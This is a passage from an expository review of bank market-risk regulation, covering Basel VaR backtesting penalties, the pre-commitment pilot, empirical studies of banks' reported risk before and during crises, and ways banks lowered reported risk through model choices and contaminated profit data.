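The calculation so far treats a dollar of capital as equally valuable whenever the bank has to hold it, which is wrong for a bank in trouble. A healthy bank can meet a higher requirement out of profits, but one that has just taken large losses may have to issue shares at a poor price or sell assets at a discount.

Let S be the capital that the bank saves by under-reporting now, P the extra capital it must hold later if the backtest catches it, and q the chance of that. Let c₁ be the yearly cost to the bank of a dollar of capital now, and c₂ the cost when the penalty falls due. If both periods last equally long, under-reporting pays whenever

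c₁ × S > q × c₂ × P

Reporting $80 million instead of $100 million lowers the bank's required capital by $60 million. In this example, the bank is certain to be caught, and a multiplier of 3.65 raises its required capital by $65 million once it reports honestly again. If capital costs 5 cents a dollar throughout, the bank gains $3 million and loses $3.25 million, so honest reporting is slightly better for it. If capital costs 20 cents now and 5 cents later, the bank gains $12 million and still loses only $3.25 million, so the penalty would have to be nearly four times as large to deter it. A bank that is short of capital today and expects to pay the penalty in good times therefore has a reason to underreport, just when the supervisor most needs an accurate number.

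Parkinson (1998), a research official at the Federal Reserve Board, noted in *Commentary* that weak banks may not care about future penalties, which the regulator might not be able to enforce against an insolvent bank. He was discussing a different penalty scheme, but the point applies equally to a multiplier.

The argument is limited because exceptions tend to arrive in turbulent markets, when capital is expensive for everyone, so a bank can't be sure that its penalty will come in good times. A bank has the most to fear from a higher multiplier if it expects to survive the turbulence but come out weak, and little to fear if it expects either to recover fully or to fail.

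### What the schedule leaves to others

If the add-ons don't deter under-reporting, the most obvious other deterrent is the loss of model approval, which would send the bank back to the standardised approach. Suppose this would double an honest bank's requirement for as long as the under-reporting had lasted. A modest chance of losing approval would then be enough to cancel the gain from under-reporting. If returns are normally distributed, the chance would need to be one in three for a bank that reports half of its true VaR, and about 4% for one that reports 80%.

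The penalty schedule is weakest against severe under-reporting, but supervisors are best placed to act there, because no bank can blame bad luck for thirty exceptions in a year. Eight exceptions are harder to judge, so the supervisor's threat to act is least credible against moderate under-reporting, where the add-ons recover part of the missing capital.

Sizova (2022), in *Banks' Next Top Model*, compared the penalty with the effect of model changes on required capital, using the disclosures of 17 American, Canadian and European banks from 2002 to 2019. The average add-on was 0.08 and the average reported ten-day VaR was just under $150 million, so the average penalty was at least $11 million of extra capital per quarter. Five of the banks never faced an add-on, while Morgan Stanley's averaged nearly $50 million. Some banks began publishing the effect of model changes in late 2013. At those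 banks, changes that loosened the model cut required capital by more than $125 million a quarter on average, while changes that tightened it added a little over $50 million. Sizova concluded that the add-ons were negligible for most banks and that supervisory action was crucial.

The comparison is rough because the penalty figure is an average that includes many quarters with no penalty, the two figures cover different years and banks, and some of the looser models may have been more accurate. Still, the gap is more than tenfold, and it supports the same conclusion as the calculation above.

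Reputation is the remaining deterrent, and the best evidence on it comes from an experiment with the Federal Reserve's rival scheme, pre-commitment.

### Letting the bank name its own capital

Under pre-commitment, the bank sets its own capital requirement and faces a penalty if its losses exceed it. The Federal Reserve's *Capital Requirements for Market Risk* (1995) proposed commitments lasting perhaps three or six months, with a penalty that grew the further cumulative losses exceeded the commitment. The Board listed fines, punitive capital charges and limits on future trading as possible penalties. The commitment could reflect everything the bank's managers knew, including how quickly they could cut positions in a falling market, which a VaR model leaves out.

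The incentive fits in one line. Suppose that each dollar of committed capital costs the bank η over the period and that each dollar of loss beyond the commitment k brings a fine of ρ. Kobayakawa (1998), in *Designing Incentive-Compatible Regulation in Banking*, sets out the condition for the cheapest commitment:

η = ρ × (probability that the loss exceeds k)

The bank keeps adding capital until another dollar costs as much as the fines that dollar is expected to avoid. If capital costs 2.5 cents a dollar per quarter and the regulator wants a 1% chance of a breach, the fine must be $2.50 for each dollar of loss beyond the committed capital. If returns are normally distributed, the bank then commits capital equal to 2.33 standard deviations of its quarterly result, so a bank with twice the risk commits twice as much.

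The same condition shows where the scheme fails. If capital costs a struggling bank 10 cents per dollar each quarter, it will accept a 4% chance of a breach under the same fine and commit about 25% less capital for the same risk. Kobayakawa, an economist at the Bank of Japan, added that a riskier bank may commit less than a safer one, depending on the shape of its losses. A bank that loses $1 billion in one quarter out of 200 and nothing otherwise has only a 0.5% chance of a breach even if it commits nothing, so it commits nothing. A bank with normally distributed results and a standard deviation of $20 million commits about $47 million.

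In *The Pre-Commitment Approach*, Kupiec and O'Brien (1997) analyze their own proposal using a fuller model of a bank. The bank pays a flat premium for deposit insurance, so it can gamble with depositors' money and leave the insurer with the losses. It divides its funds among loans, safe bonds and risky securities that are fairly priced and earn it nothing extra on average. If trading losses exceed the commitment, the bank pays a fine per dollar of excess, but only if it is still solvent.

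In the most idealized version of the model, where banks can raise share capital at no cost and buy securities of unlimited risk, the fine works only if the bank has profitable loans to make. Without them, it does best by either taking no risk or betting everything. The fine changes neither strategy, because a safe bank never pays it and a bank that bets everything either wins or goes bankrupt.

The results improved when Kupiec and O'Brien made share capital costly. They simulated twelve banks with different lending opportunities and measured how much the under-priced insurance was worth to them. Without any capital rule, this subsidy was worth 69 units. A fine of one dollar per dollar of excess loss cut it to about 21, a two-dollar fine to 11 and a three-dollar fine to 10. The one-dollar fine reduced the value of the banks' shares by less than 4%, partly because banks that stopped gambling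 made more profitable loans. But a minority of banks kept gambling even at the highest rate. A rate high enough to influence the worst banks would overcharge banks with good trading businesses, and setting a separate rate for each bank would require the regulator to know the bank as well as an insider does. Kupiec and O'Brien suggested lower rates for banks with more capital, because those banks have more of their own money to lose.

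Prescott (1997), in *The Pre-Commitment Approach in a Model of Regulatory Banking Capital*, treated the proposal as a menu of contracts, derived the best schedule of fines, and found that the proposal's own schedules were inefficient and might require high fines. Kobayakawa wanted regulators to offer pairs of capital levels and penalty rates designed so that risky and safe banks would pick different pairs. Parkinson objected that regulators could not realistically learn enough about each bank's opportunities and funding costs to set those pairs correctly.

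Daripa and Varotto (1998), in *Value at Risk and Precommitment*, raised the problem that shareholders pay the fine, while managers and traders choose the positions and can lose no more than their jobs. If managers and traders also want the fame that comes with spectacular profits, shareholders can restrain them only by giving up some of their own returns, so they will not restrain them fully. Daripa and Varotto proposed returning a bank to fixed capital rules for some time after a breach, which would hurt the risk-loving manager directly. They also argued that a VaR-based requirement avoids the problem because it ties capital to positions. Parkinson found this implausible, since the positions that destroyed the British bank Barings in 1995 were hidden from senior management and would not have entered any VaR figure.

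### The pilot

The New York Clearing House organised a trial in which ten large banks used pre-commitment for four quarters from October 1996. *Pilot Exercise*, Considine's (1998) report for the Clearing House, found that no bank lost more than it had committed. The commitments were generally well below the capital the internal models approach would have required, and the banks concluded that the multiplier of three was too high.

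None of the ten banks in the trial made a cumulative loss in any quarter, so, as Parkinson pointed out, they would have passed with commitments of zero. The commitments were also not comparable across banks. One bank's quarterly trading profit was five to seven times its commitment, while another's was less than its commitment.

The banks had assumed that public disclosure would be the only penalty for a breach, and they argued that it should be. Considine said in American Banker's *Precommitment System For Market-Risk Capital Said to Succeed* that they had been conservative because they did not want their peers or their main regulator to know that they had gone through their capital. That is some evidence that reputation matters, though it comes from the banks' own representative, and the banks still committed less capital than the Basel formula produced. The Federal Reserve had also seen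 that disclosure could discourage caution, because a bank that committed a lot of capital might look riskier to investors.

Pre-commitment went no further at the international level. In 1998 Parkinson said the Basel Committee was not actively considering it, and suggested a compromise. A bank could choose a capital figure below three times VaR, subject to a floor, and a loss beyond that figure would return the bank to the ordinary rule with a multiplier above three. Unlike the Basel schedule, this would have rewarded accurate banks.

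### How large would an honest penalty have to be?

Later theorists asked which penalties would make truthful reporting the bank's best choice. Sizova lists four earlier theoretical papers on banks' use of internal models, by Prescott (2004), Cuoco and Liu (2006), Colliard (2019) and Leitner and Yilmaz (2019), and builds on the first three. Prescott assumed that banks are indifferent to risk and that the penalty is a fixed amount. Colliard also assumed indifference to risk, but included a reward for banks whose losses stay below a threshold. In both models, capital stops rising with risk for the riskiest banks, because the regulator saves on audits by not distinguishing between them. Cuoco and Liu instead assumed that banks dislike risk, as Sizova does.

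In Sizova's model, a bank knows the probability ω that its investment will fail and reports a probability to the regulator, who can't observe the true one. The report determines the capital K that the bank must hold and the penalty T that it pays if the investment fails. For a bank that is indifferent to risk, the truth is the best report when

K′(ω) = −ω × T′(ω)

A bank gains nothing by reporting a slightly lower risk if the capital it saves is no more than the increase in the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. If that chance is 25%, the penalty must rise by $4 for every dollar of capital saved, and if it is 1%, by $100. Pre-commitment follows the same rule, since the fine must equal the cost of capital divided by the chance of a breach. Smaller penalties are enough for banks that dislike risk, because they give a possible loss more weight than its expected value.

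In this model, the optimal penalty is highest for the banks that report the lowest risk, because a false report does the most damage when the capital requirement is smallest. The Basel add-on instead shrinks as reported VaR falls, because it is a multiple of that VaR.

Sizova's data suggest that penalties worried banks less than regulators assumed in the Basel schedule. Banks with more exceptions over the past year were less likely to switch to a stricter model, whereas a cautious bank would have been more likely to do so. Sizova also warns that the later Basel III rules weaken the incentive further by halving the add-ons. But the same reform halved the minimum multiplier, from 3 to 1.5, so the largest add-on is still a third of the base. By the reasoning behind the table above, the proportional gain from under-reporting is about the same as before.

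## How accurate were banks' reported risks in calm years and in crises?

The first studies of real bank records found far too few exceptions, and most of those fell within a few weeks of one another. Supervisors had reason to expect too many, because under the 1996 schedule a bank that reports too little risk holds less capital.

### Six American banks, 1998 to 2000

Banks keep their daily VaR and trading results confidential, and in the 1990s economists mostly tested risk models on illustrative portfolios. *How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?* (Berkowitz and O'Brien, 2001) was the first study of the models banks actually used. Berkowitz and O'Brien obtained the daily records that six large US banks kept for their regulatory backtests, mostly from January 1998 to March 2000. To keep the banks anonymous, they divided each bank's figures by the standard deviation of its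 daily results.

The records cover 3,640 trading days across the six banks, so accurate models would have produced about 36 exceptions, but the banks had 16. One bank had none, and only one had more than three. At four of the banks, the average VaR was 1.6 to 3.3 times the loss that the bank actually exceeded on 1% of days.

Fourteen of the 16 exceptions came between August and October 1998, when Russia defaulted on its debt and a large American hedge fund nearly collapsed. The exception rate was 3.6% in those three months and 0.06% on all other days. At one bank, the average exception exceeded the VaR by almost six standard deviations. Under a normal distribution, the chance of a loss exceeding the VaR by even one standard deviation is 0.04%.

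Berkowitz and O'Brien then compared the banks' models with a much simpler one that knew nothing about the banks' positions. It was a GARCH model, a standard method for tracking volatility that changes over time. In its usual form,

tomorrow's variance = b₀ + b₁ × today's estimated variance + b₂ × (today's surprise)²

where the surprise is the gap between today's result and the expected one. Suppose that b₀ is 0.05, b₁ is 0.85, b₂ is 0.10 and the variance has been steady at 1. A loss of four standard deviations raises the next day's variance to 2.5, and the VaR rises by almost 60% overnight.

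This model had exceptions on 1.2% of days, close to the target, and its average VaR was lower than the bank's own at five of the six banks. In the three bad months, its VaR rose by 80% to 250% at four of the five banks that had exceptions, while the banks' own VaRs ended between 20% lower and 30% higher than before. The comparison slightly favors the simple model, because Berkowitz and O'Brien fitted it to the first 165 days with hindsight. Its exceptions also still clustered at two banks. Even so, the banks' systems, which tracked thousands of market prices and tens of thousands of positions, did no better overall than a formula that used only past profits and losses.

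### Two exceptions in 7,354 days

In Canada, the number of exceptions fell even further short of what accurate models would have produced. Pérignon, Deng and Wang (2008), in *Do banks overstate their Value-at-Risk?*, studied the six largest Canadian banks, which published charts of daily VaR and trading results in their annual reports. Neither the banks nor the regulators would supply the data behind the charts, so the researchers wrote software to extract it. Accurate models would have produced 74 exceptions over the 7,354 trading days, but the banks had two. The researchers estimated that the banks overstated their risk by 19% to 79%.

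In an earlier version of the project, *How Accurate Are Value-at-Risk Models at Canadian Commercial Banks?*, Wang and Deng (2006) measured the excess by cutting each bank's VaR by a fixed percentage until the number of exceptions was about what an accurate model should produce. Four of the six banks needed a cut of more than half. If Bank of Montreal had reported only a fifth of its VaR every day, it would have had 10 exceptions in 1,268 days, still slightly fewer than expected.

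Pérignon and Smith (2010), in *The level and quality of Value-at-Risk disclosure by commercial banks*, scored how much American and international banks published about their market risk from 1996 to 2005. Banks disclosed more over the period, but their published VaR showed no sign of becoming more accurate.

### Why so few?

Banks had fewer exceptions than expected partly because they counted fees and commissions in their daily results but left them out of their VaR. When Berkowitz and O'Brien subtracted each bank's average daily profit from its results, the exception rate rose to about 1%. This presumably overcorrects by removing some trading profit along with the fees. The correction barely changed the exception rates of the three most cautious banks, and it made the clustering of exceptions in 1998 worse.

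The Canadian figures support the same conclusion. An unchanged portfolio should lose money on somewhat less than half of all days. National Bank of Canada lost money on 39.6% of days, but Bank of Montreal did so on only 2.2%. Wang and Deng understood from the annual reports that Bank of Montreal used hypothetical results, which assume an unchanged portfolio and leave out fees, but it is hard to see how such a portfolio could make money on 98 days out of 100.

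Frésard, Pérignon and Wilhelmsson (2010) found that most banks validated their models against results that included fees, commissions and the day's own trading. In their data and simulations, this practice could lead supervisors to accept faulty models and could significantly reduce required capital. A low exception count in a calm year is therefore weak evidence that a bank's model was cautious, because fee income could also have kept reported losses below a VaR that was too low.

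A second explanation is that banks did not fully account for diversification. Some calculated a VaR for each group of positions and added them up, as the rules required when banks calculated them separately. Two independent desks with a VaR of $10 million each have a combined VaR of about $14 million if their results are normally distributed, but adding them gives $20 million. Several of the most cautious banks in the American sample relied heavily on this method, and Pérignon and colleagues thought the same problem contributed to the Canadian banks' excessive VaRs.

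Later evidence from the United States counts against underestimated diversification as a general explanation for banks' high VaRs. In *Diversification and Value-at-Risk*, Pérignon and Smith (2010) estimated the diversification benefit at major American banks and found that the banks' own figures were very close to these estimates and quite often larger. If total VaR was too high and the diversification benefit was about right, the VaRs for separate categories, such as interest rates and currencies, must also have been too high.

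The remaining explanation is that banks were deliberately cautious. The backtest penalizes a bank for too many exceptions but not for too few. In *Comments on "How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?"* (2001), Manganelli, an economist at the European Central Bank, named this asymmetry as a cause of the high risk figures. Wang and Deng added that investors and depositors may read any exception as a danger sign. Berkowitz and O'Brien reasoned that a bank should be more cautious the less it trusts its model, and the three most cautious banks had less modelling experience and generally simpler models.

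Overstating risk also cost banks little. Hendricks and Hirtle estimated that the market-risk charge was a small part of a large American bank's required capital, so even a bank that doubled its reported VaR would have needed only modestly more capital, and it would have avoided having to explain exceptions. Banks had an incentive to under-report risk, but in a calm year it may have been too small to matter.

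Fee income probably explains most of the gap at the typical bank, while caution and crude addition of risks explain the extreme cases. Neither kind of bank had a VaR that would rise when markets became dangerous.

### 2007 to 2009

O'Brien and Szerszeń (2014), in *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, repeated the American study with daily data from five large banks. The data start in the early 2000s for most of the banks and run through the financial crisis, which they dated from June 2007, when the market for mortgage securities began to collapse. Before then, the banks had exceptions on 0% to 0.4% of days. During the crisis, the best bank had exceptions on 2.7% of days and the worst on 10%, or about 7 and 25 days a year.

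Over the whole period, the exception rate at four of the five banks was not statistically distinguishable from 1%. A supervisor who looked only at this average would have concluded that most of the models worked, even though the VaR was much too high for years and then much too low for months. Tests for clustered exceptions rejected all five banks' models.

Deutsche Bank reported 12 exceptions for 2007 and 35 for 2008 in its 2008 annual report. It counted them using hypothetical results for positions held unchanged, so fee income could not have hidden any. Both totals are in the red zone, so they would lead to the same multiplier.

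Thirty-five exceptions in a year could mean that a bank had been reporting half of its true risk all along, or equally that its model was too cautious until 2007 and then did not adjust enough as risk rose.

### Why historical simulation reacts slowly

Three of the five banks that O'Brien and Szerszeń studied used historical simulation, which applies past price moves to current positions. The banks' price histories covered one to five years, averaging about three, and the most recent data were on average about a month old. The Basel rules required at least a year of data, to stop banks from basing their VaR on a short quiet spell.

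Suppose a bank has a fixed portfolio and a 500-day history, its daily results are normally distributed with a standard deviation of $10 million, and it accurately reports a VaR of $23 million. If volatility suddenly doubles, the true VaR rises to $47 million. The reported VaR lags because each new day replaces only one of the 500 observations, so calm days still make up most of the history at first. The table shows how the reported VaR would typically catch up.

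| Trading days since volatility doubled | Reported VaR | Chance of an exception that day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $23 million | 12% |
| 20 | $25 million | 10% |
| 60 | $29 million | 7% |
| 125 | $35 million | 4% |
| 250 | $41 million | 2% |
| 500 | $47 million | 1% |

The bank would expect about six exceptions in the first 60 days and about a dozen in the first year, enough for the red zone, even though it followed the approved method correctly and hid nothing. After a crisis, the VaR is also slow to fall, because the extreme days stay in the history until the window has moved past them.

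To separate the effect of the method from the effect of the banks' caution, O'Brien and Szerszeń ran a two-year historical simulation on each bank's past trading results. Before the crisis, the simulation produced exceptions on about 1.4% of days on average, so it lacked the excess caution of the banks' own estimates. During the crisis, it produced exceptions on 2.7% to 6.8% of days, and they clustered. The slow reaction therefore came largely from the method, and banks that used it would have underestimated their risk in the crisis even if they had tried to be accurate.

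Historical simulation provided some information about risk. Pérignon and Smith found in their disclosure study that it contained very little information about future volatility, but O'Brien and Szerszeń found that most of the banks' VaRs tended to be higher before days with larger gains or losses. One likely reason is that the banks applied past prices to their current positions, so VaR changed with the positions even if it was slow to reflect changes in the market.

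The GARCH models again did better than the banks' models in the crisis, with fewer exceptions and little sign of clustering. They still had too many exceptions, and they overreacted to very large one-day losses because, as the formula above shows, a single shock raises the estimate for days afterwards even if no more shocks follow. They also estimate risk only for the whole portfolio, so a bank can't use them to see which desk is taking the risk.

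O'Brien and Szerszeń (2017) extended their data in *An evaluation of bank measures for market risk* and found that the banks went back to reporting too much risk after the crisis. Tran, Gilder and Joseph studied seven banks from 2001 to 2014 in *Value-at-Risk at Commercial Banks Before, During and After Financial Crisis* and also concluded that internal models tended to overstate VaR.

### March 2020

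The next shock came in March 2020, when the pandemic moved markets far more than prices from the preceding years implied. The multiplier was about to rise at banks whose models had not yet adjusted, and supervisors intervened within weeks.

At the end of March, the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority let banks offset the effect of new exceptions by reducing a separate capital requirement for risks that VaR leaves out. On 16 April, the European Central Bank lowered the part of the multiplier that supervisors set at their discretion, to compensate for increases in the part that depends on exceptions. Both planned to review the relief after six months. An EU law of June 2020 let supervisors leave out of the calculation any exceptions from 2020 and 2021 that did not result from deficiencies in the model.

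There is a good case for the relief. In 1996 the Basel Committee had allowed for leniency after a sudden, major shift in markets, and the pandemic fit that description well. A higher multiplier then would also have given banks a reason to sell or stop trading, which would have made the turmoil worse. The European Central Bank said it granted the relief so that banks could keep making markets.

The case against suspending penalties in a crisis is that supervisors would then rarely apply them, because few exceptions happen at other times. If supervisors had excused every exception between August and October 1998, the six American banks would have been left with two in 3,255 days. Banks that expect the suspension also have less reason to pay for a model that adapts quickly.

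The British and European Central Bank measures seem easier to defend than the EU law, because they eased the capital charge without changing the count of exceptions. Supervisors could still ask how long each bank had taken to adjust. The law requires them to decide whether the market or the model caused the exceptions, and with historical simulation both usually do. In the example above, the market caused the first few exceptions, but a model that adjusted immediately would have had two or three in the year instead of a dozen.

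### What a clean record predicted

The most direct evidence on whether the traffic light identifies good models comes from the four banks for which O'Brien and Szerszeń report full results both before and during the crisis. The table compares each bank's average VaR with the loss it exceeded on 1% of days. A ratio of 1 means the VaR was about right on average.

| Bank | Days with exceptions, before June 2007 | VaR relative to actual 1% loss | Days with exceptions, crisis | VaR relative to actual 1% loss |
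|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 1.8 | 4.0% | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0% | 2.3 | 10.0% | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.8 | 3.4% | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0% | 3.5 | 5.1% | 0.30 |

Banks 2 and 4 had no exceptions and the largest safety margins before the crisis, but they did worst once it began. A supervisor who had used the pre-crisis record to decide which models to trust would have chosen theirs, though four banks are too few to show that a spotless record is a bad sign.

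A finer test before the crisis would not have helped much either. In the calm years, the correlation between a bank's VaR and the size of the next day's gain or loss was 0.30 at Bank 4 and 0.05 at Bank 1. In the crisis, it fell to about zero at Bank 4 and rose to 0.13 at Bank 1. The calm years had not tested how either model would respond to a large change in volatility.

The penalty was also too small for errors of this size. Bank 2's VaR would have had to be twelve times as large to match the loss the bank exceeded on 1% of crisis days, but the largest add-on raises required capital by only a third. If the bank's ten-day VaR was about 3.16 times its average one-day VaR, the basic formula with the maximum multiplier would have required capital of about 8.7 of the study's standardised units, but the bank lost more than 26 units on its worst day.

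## How did banks make their reported risk look smaller?

Banks chose the model, the data and often the definition of profit, and each choice could lower the risk they reported or hide the exceptions that followed. A model that adjusts slowly to new prices can also understate risk in a crisis without anyone intending it. Evidence of how banks used these choices comes from comparisons across many banks and from emails and recorded calls about one very large loss at JPMorgan Chase.

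### Weaker banks had more exceptions

In *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) asked whether banks under-report risk more when their capital is low. They collected VaR figures and exception counts by hand from the public filings of 16 large American, Canadian and European banks. The sample has 497 quarterly observations from 2002 to 2013.

An accurate 99% model should produce 0.63 exceptions in a quarter of 63 trading days, and the banks averaged 0.54. As in the earlier American studies, the rate varied widely over time. The banks averaged 0.09 exceptions per quarter before 2007, 1.52 from 2007 to 2009, and 0.15 after that.

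The test relies on a useful property of exception counts. A bank that takes more risk should report a higher VaR, but it should still have exceptions on 1% of days. If exceptions become more frequent after a bank's equity falls, extra risk-taking can't explain the change unless the model measures the new risks badly. Begley and colleagues therefore estimated

exceptions next quarter = β × equity + bank effect + quarter effect + other controls

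where equity is the logarithm of the bank's equity as a share of its assets at the start of the quarter. The bank effect removes lasting differences between banks, such as modelling skill, and the quarter effect removes shocks that hit all banks at once.

When equity was one standard deviation lower, a bank had 1.17 more exceptions in the following quarter, more than twice the average of 0.54. Begley and colleagues calculated that understating VaR by about 20% would produce this increase. This is consistent with the earlier calculation for normally distributed results, in which a bank reporting 80% of its true VaR has about 1.3 more exceptions a quarter than an honest bank.

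However, a fall of one standard deviation is large, cutting equity by almost 40%, for example from 5.6% of assets to 3.4%. The standard deviation also reflects differences between banks, so an ordinary change at a single bank would have a much smaller effect.

The link was stronger when banks had more to gain from under-reporting. It came almost entirely from banks whose trading risk was large relative to their equity. It was nearly twice as strong after a quarter in which the bank's shares fell by at least 5%, which makes raising new capital harder. In the last quarter of 2008, after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, one standard deviation less equity was associated with 4.35 more exceptions.

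By then, more money was also at stake than in the 1990s. Begley and colleagues estimated that the VaR-based requirement averaged $1.7 billion per bank in 2008, about half of what the banks paid in dividends that year.

### Incentive or bad model?

In a crisis, honest modelling mistakes might be concentrated in the quarters after a bank's equity falls, though Begley and colleagues argued that they would not be. Suppose a bank loses equity because it holds a lot of mortgage securities and their prices collapse. Those securities then stay volatile for months while the bank's model still relies mostly on data from calm periods, so exceptions follow low equity even if nobody has deliberately understated the risk. The quarter effect doesn't fully correct for this, because it removes only what all banks had in common, and this bank was hit harder than the others.

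Several checks by Begley and colleagues address this objection. Their result held when they dropped 2007, the year in which models had the least time to adjust. It also held when they controlled for the mix of risks in the trading book and for how closely the bank's shares had followed mortgage securities over the previous two years. When they controlled for the previous quarter's exceptions, which indicate a stale model, the effect shrank by about 25% but remained.

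They also compared banks on either side of the line between the green and yellow zones. A bank's zone depends on its exceptions over four quarters, so they sorted banks by their count over the previous three. Banks with up to three exceptions formed the green group, because a typical quarter would leave them with four at most, and banks with four to eight formed the yellow group.

A bank just below the line between the green and yellow zones has a strong reason to be careful, because a fifth exception brings scrutiny and a higher multiplier. A bank above the line already faces most of those consequences, so it has less reason to avoid further exceptions. The quality of banks' models should not change abruptly at the line, so a jump in exceptions there would suggest that incentives are responsible. Among banks with two to seven earlier exceptions, those in the yellow group averaged 2.48 exceptions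 in the next quarter, nearly five times the green group's 0.50.

One weakness of the comparison is that only 24 of the 445 bank-quarters were in the yellow group. The line is also less clear than it looks, because an honest bank with four exceptions in three quarters has a 53% chance of having none in the next and staying in the green zone. Banks with four earlier exceptions also went on to have more exceptions than any other group below the line, although they had the most to lose from another one and so should have been the most careful. Since exceptions cluster, a model that adjusts slowly in a turbulent market would produce the same pattern.

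Begley and colleagues' results support the incentive explanation. They found no meaningful jump when they moved the line between the green and yellow groups to other exception counts. The gap between the groups was still a little over one exception after they included bank and quarter effects. Within a narrow band around the line, low equity also predicted more exceptions in the yellow group than in the green.

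The result depends on the crisis years, from mid-2007 to the end of 2009. Without them, the effect of equity is indistinguishable from zero once bank and quarter effects are included. This would be expected under either explanation, because capital was most expensive in the crisis and slow models also performed worst then. UBS, Deutsche Bank and Credit Suisse account for more than half of all exceptions in the sample, although about 70% of the banks showed a link in the same direction.

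Another test used reported VaR itself, so its result doesn't depend on how losses turned out. A bank's VaR normally rises after markets have been volatile. Begley and colleagues found that it rose less when the bank had little equity, as it would if the bank were choosing volatility assumptions that kept VaR low. The effect was small and only borderline significant. Together, the tests make it likely that some banks under-reported risk during the crisis, but they don't show which banks did so or how much of the understatement came from ordinary model failure.

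### Three choices inside the model

The Basel rules let banks calculate the same VaR in several ways. In *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova recorded which methods 17 large banks used between 2002 and 2019 and compared the results.

A bank can choose between historical simulation and its main alternative, Monte Carlo simulation, which estimates volatilities and correlations from past data and uses them to generate thousands of random scenarios, including combinations of market moves that have never occurred. The bank can also calculate its ten-day VaR either by scaling up its one-day VaR or by simulating ten-day price moves directly. Direct simulation gives a lower number if prices tend to partly reverse within ten days. Finally, the bank chooses how much past data to use beyond the required year.

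| Choice | More conservative option | Reported VaR compared with the softer option | Exceptions compared with the softer option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation method | Monte Carlo | 10% higher | 57% fewer |
| Ten-day figure | Scale up the one-day VaR | 13% higher | 70% fewer |
| Length of data | More than one year | 50% higher | 38% more |

The VaR percentages are the lowest of several estimates. The two columns are consistent for the simulation method and the ten-day figure, since a higher VaR should mean fewer exceptions. The last row is odd because banks with longer data histories reported more risk but still had more exceptions, though the difference in exceptions shrank and became statistically insignificant when 2008 and 2009 were excluded. Only one bank, Morgan Stanley, changed the length of its data during the period, so this row mostly compares different banks, and much of the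 50% may reflect other differences between them.

Banks that used the softer options were not noticeably more likely to have their multipliers raised. The average bank had 0.35 exceptions a quarter, far below the 1.25 a quarter that would put it in the yellow zone over a year. Banks could therefore be overly cautious, as described earlier, and still make strategic choices, because a bank whose VaR was too high could lower it considerably before the test flagged it.

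Banks with less equity were on average about 30% less likely to choose the conservative options. That alone does not show that they were hiding risk, because a weak bank might hold a safer portfolio. The accepted version of *Strategic Risk Modelling by Banks* (Merrouche, Mariathasan and Sizova, 2026) adds that banks using a less conservative simulation method had more market risk but reported less of it to the regulator.

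A bank could also prefer the softer methods for innocent reasons. Historical simulation is simpler and easier to explain to managers, and it makes no assumption about the shape of the loss distribution. Banks seldom switched simulation methods, so few can have been changing them every time their capital ran low.

Supervisors seem to have limited how much banks could lower their reported risk through model changes that needed their approval. The banks disclosed 252 such changes, and about 60% of these lowered required capital. Banks with low equity were 12 to 14 percentage points less likely than others to move to a stricter model, but no more likely to move to a looser one. Mariathasan and colleagues take this as a sign that supervisors held weak banks back. The disclosures cover only approved changes, however, so they can't show how often supervisors refused.

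### The same portfolio, different answers

The studies so far compare banks that held different positions. In 2013 the Basel Committee removed that difference by having banks model identical hypothetical portfolios, much as it had in 1994, and the banks' figures again differed widely. Begley and colleagues cite the exercise as evidence that a bank's assumptions can substantially change its risk estimate. These assumptions include the volatility of each asset, the correlations between assets, and the length and weighting of the price history.

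If the effects estimated in the table above multiply, a bank that takes the conservative option on simulation method and ten-day scaling reports about 24% more risk than one that takes the softer option on both. Including the less reliable estimate for data length raises the difference to almost 90%. At a multiplier of three, the second bank might then hold $300 million of capital against a portfolio for which the first holds about $560 million.

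The 2013 exercise is strong evidence of discretion because the positions were the same, so the differences in reported risk had to come from the models or from what each supervisor required of them. It also shows that discretion remained after fifteen years of common standards.

The exercise can't show why a bank's figure was low. Some banks will be below the middle of any range, and a low figure might come from a method the bank adopted years earlier for good reasons. A bank also saves no capital by reporting a low figure for a made-up portfolio, and there are no losses to compare with the forecast unless someone tracks the portfolio's value afterwards. Finding intent would require checking whether the same banks repeatedly reported low figures, whether they were short of capital, and whether they changed their assumptions when capital became scarce. Begley and colleagues and Mariathasan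 and colleagues looked for the last two patterns in real portfolios.

### Profits that hid losses

A bank could also leave its VaR unchanged and compare it with a profit figure that included fees and the results of trading during the day. Economists call such a figure contaminated.

Suppose a bank's true one-day VaR is $10 million, but it reports $8 million. Its positions should lose more than $8 million on about eight days a year, enough for the yellow zone. But if each day's result also includes $2 million of fees and steady trading income, a $9 million loss on the positions becomes a $7 million loss, which is not an exception. The positions now have to lose more than $10 million to cause an exception. That happens on 1% of days, the rate expected of an accurate model, even though the bank has understated its risk by a fifth.

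The practice was almost universal. Frésard, Pérignon and Wilhelmsson (2010), in *The Pernicious Effects of Contaminated Data in Risk Management*, read 714 annual reports that 189 of the world's largest banks published for 2005 to 2008. They sorted the 631 reports that disclosed VaR information by the kind of profit figure used:

| Profit figure in the backtest | Share of reports | Average exceptions a year | Outside the green zone |
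|---|---|---|---|
| No fees, no trading during the day | 5.7% | 6.12 | 23.5% |
| Trading during the day, no fees | 1.4% | 4.75 | 25.0% |
| Fees, no trading during the day | 22.5% | 3.28 | 17.4% |
| Both | 70.4% | 2.14 | 10.8% |

The shares may overstate the problem a little, because Frésard and colleagues counted a bank's figure as contaminated unless its report said otherwise. The exception counts come from only 235 reports, 34 of which used clean data. The median was one exception a year both for banks with clean data and for banks that included everything, so a few very bad years, one with 50 exceptions, account for much of the gap between the averages. Clean data was also more common among the largest banks. Still, banks with clean data had significantly more exceptions after Frésard and colleagues controlled for size, trading activity, country and year.

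One estimate is that contaminated backtesting data could reduce an average bank's market-risk capital by 17%. The figure compares a multiplier of 3.5, for six exceptions, with a multiplier of 3. The reduction is actually 14%, because 17% is the increase in capital when the multiplier rises from 3 to 3.5.

Contamination can also make a bank's results look worse, because losses on trading during the day can add exceptions. La Caixa, a Spanish bank, published its exception counts for both clean and contaminated data. In 2007 it had eight exceptions with clean data and three with contaminated data. In 2008, when markets were volatile, it had five with clean data and nine with contaminated data.

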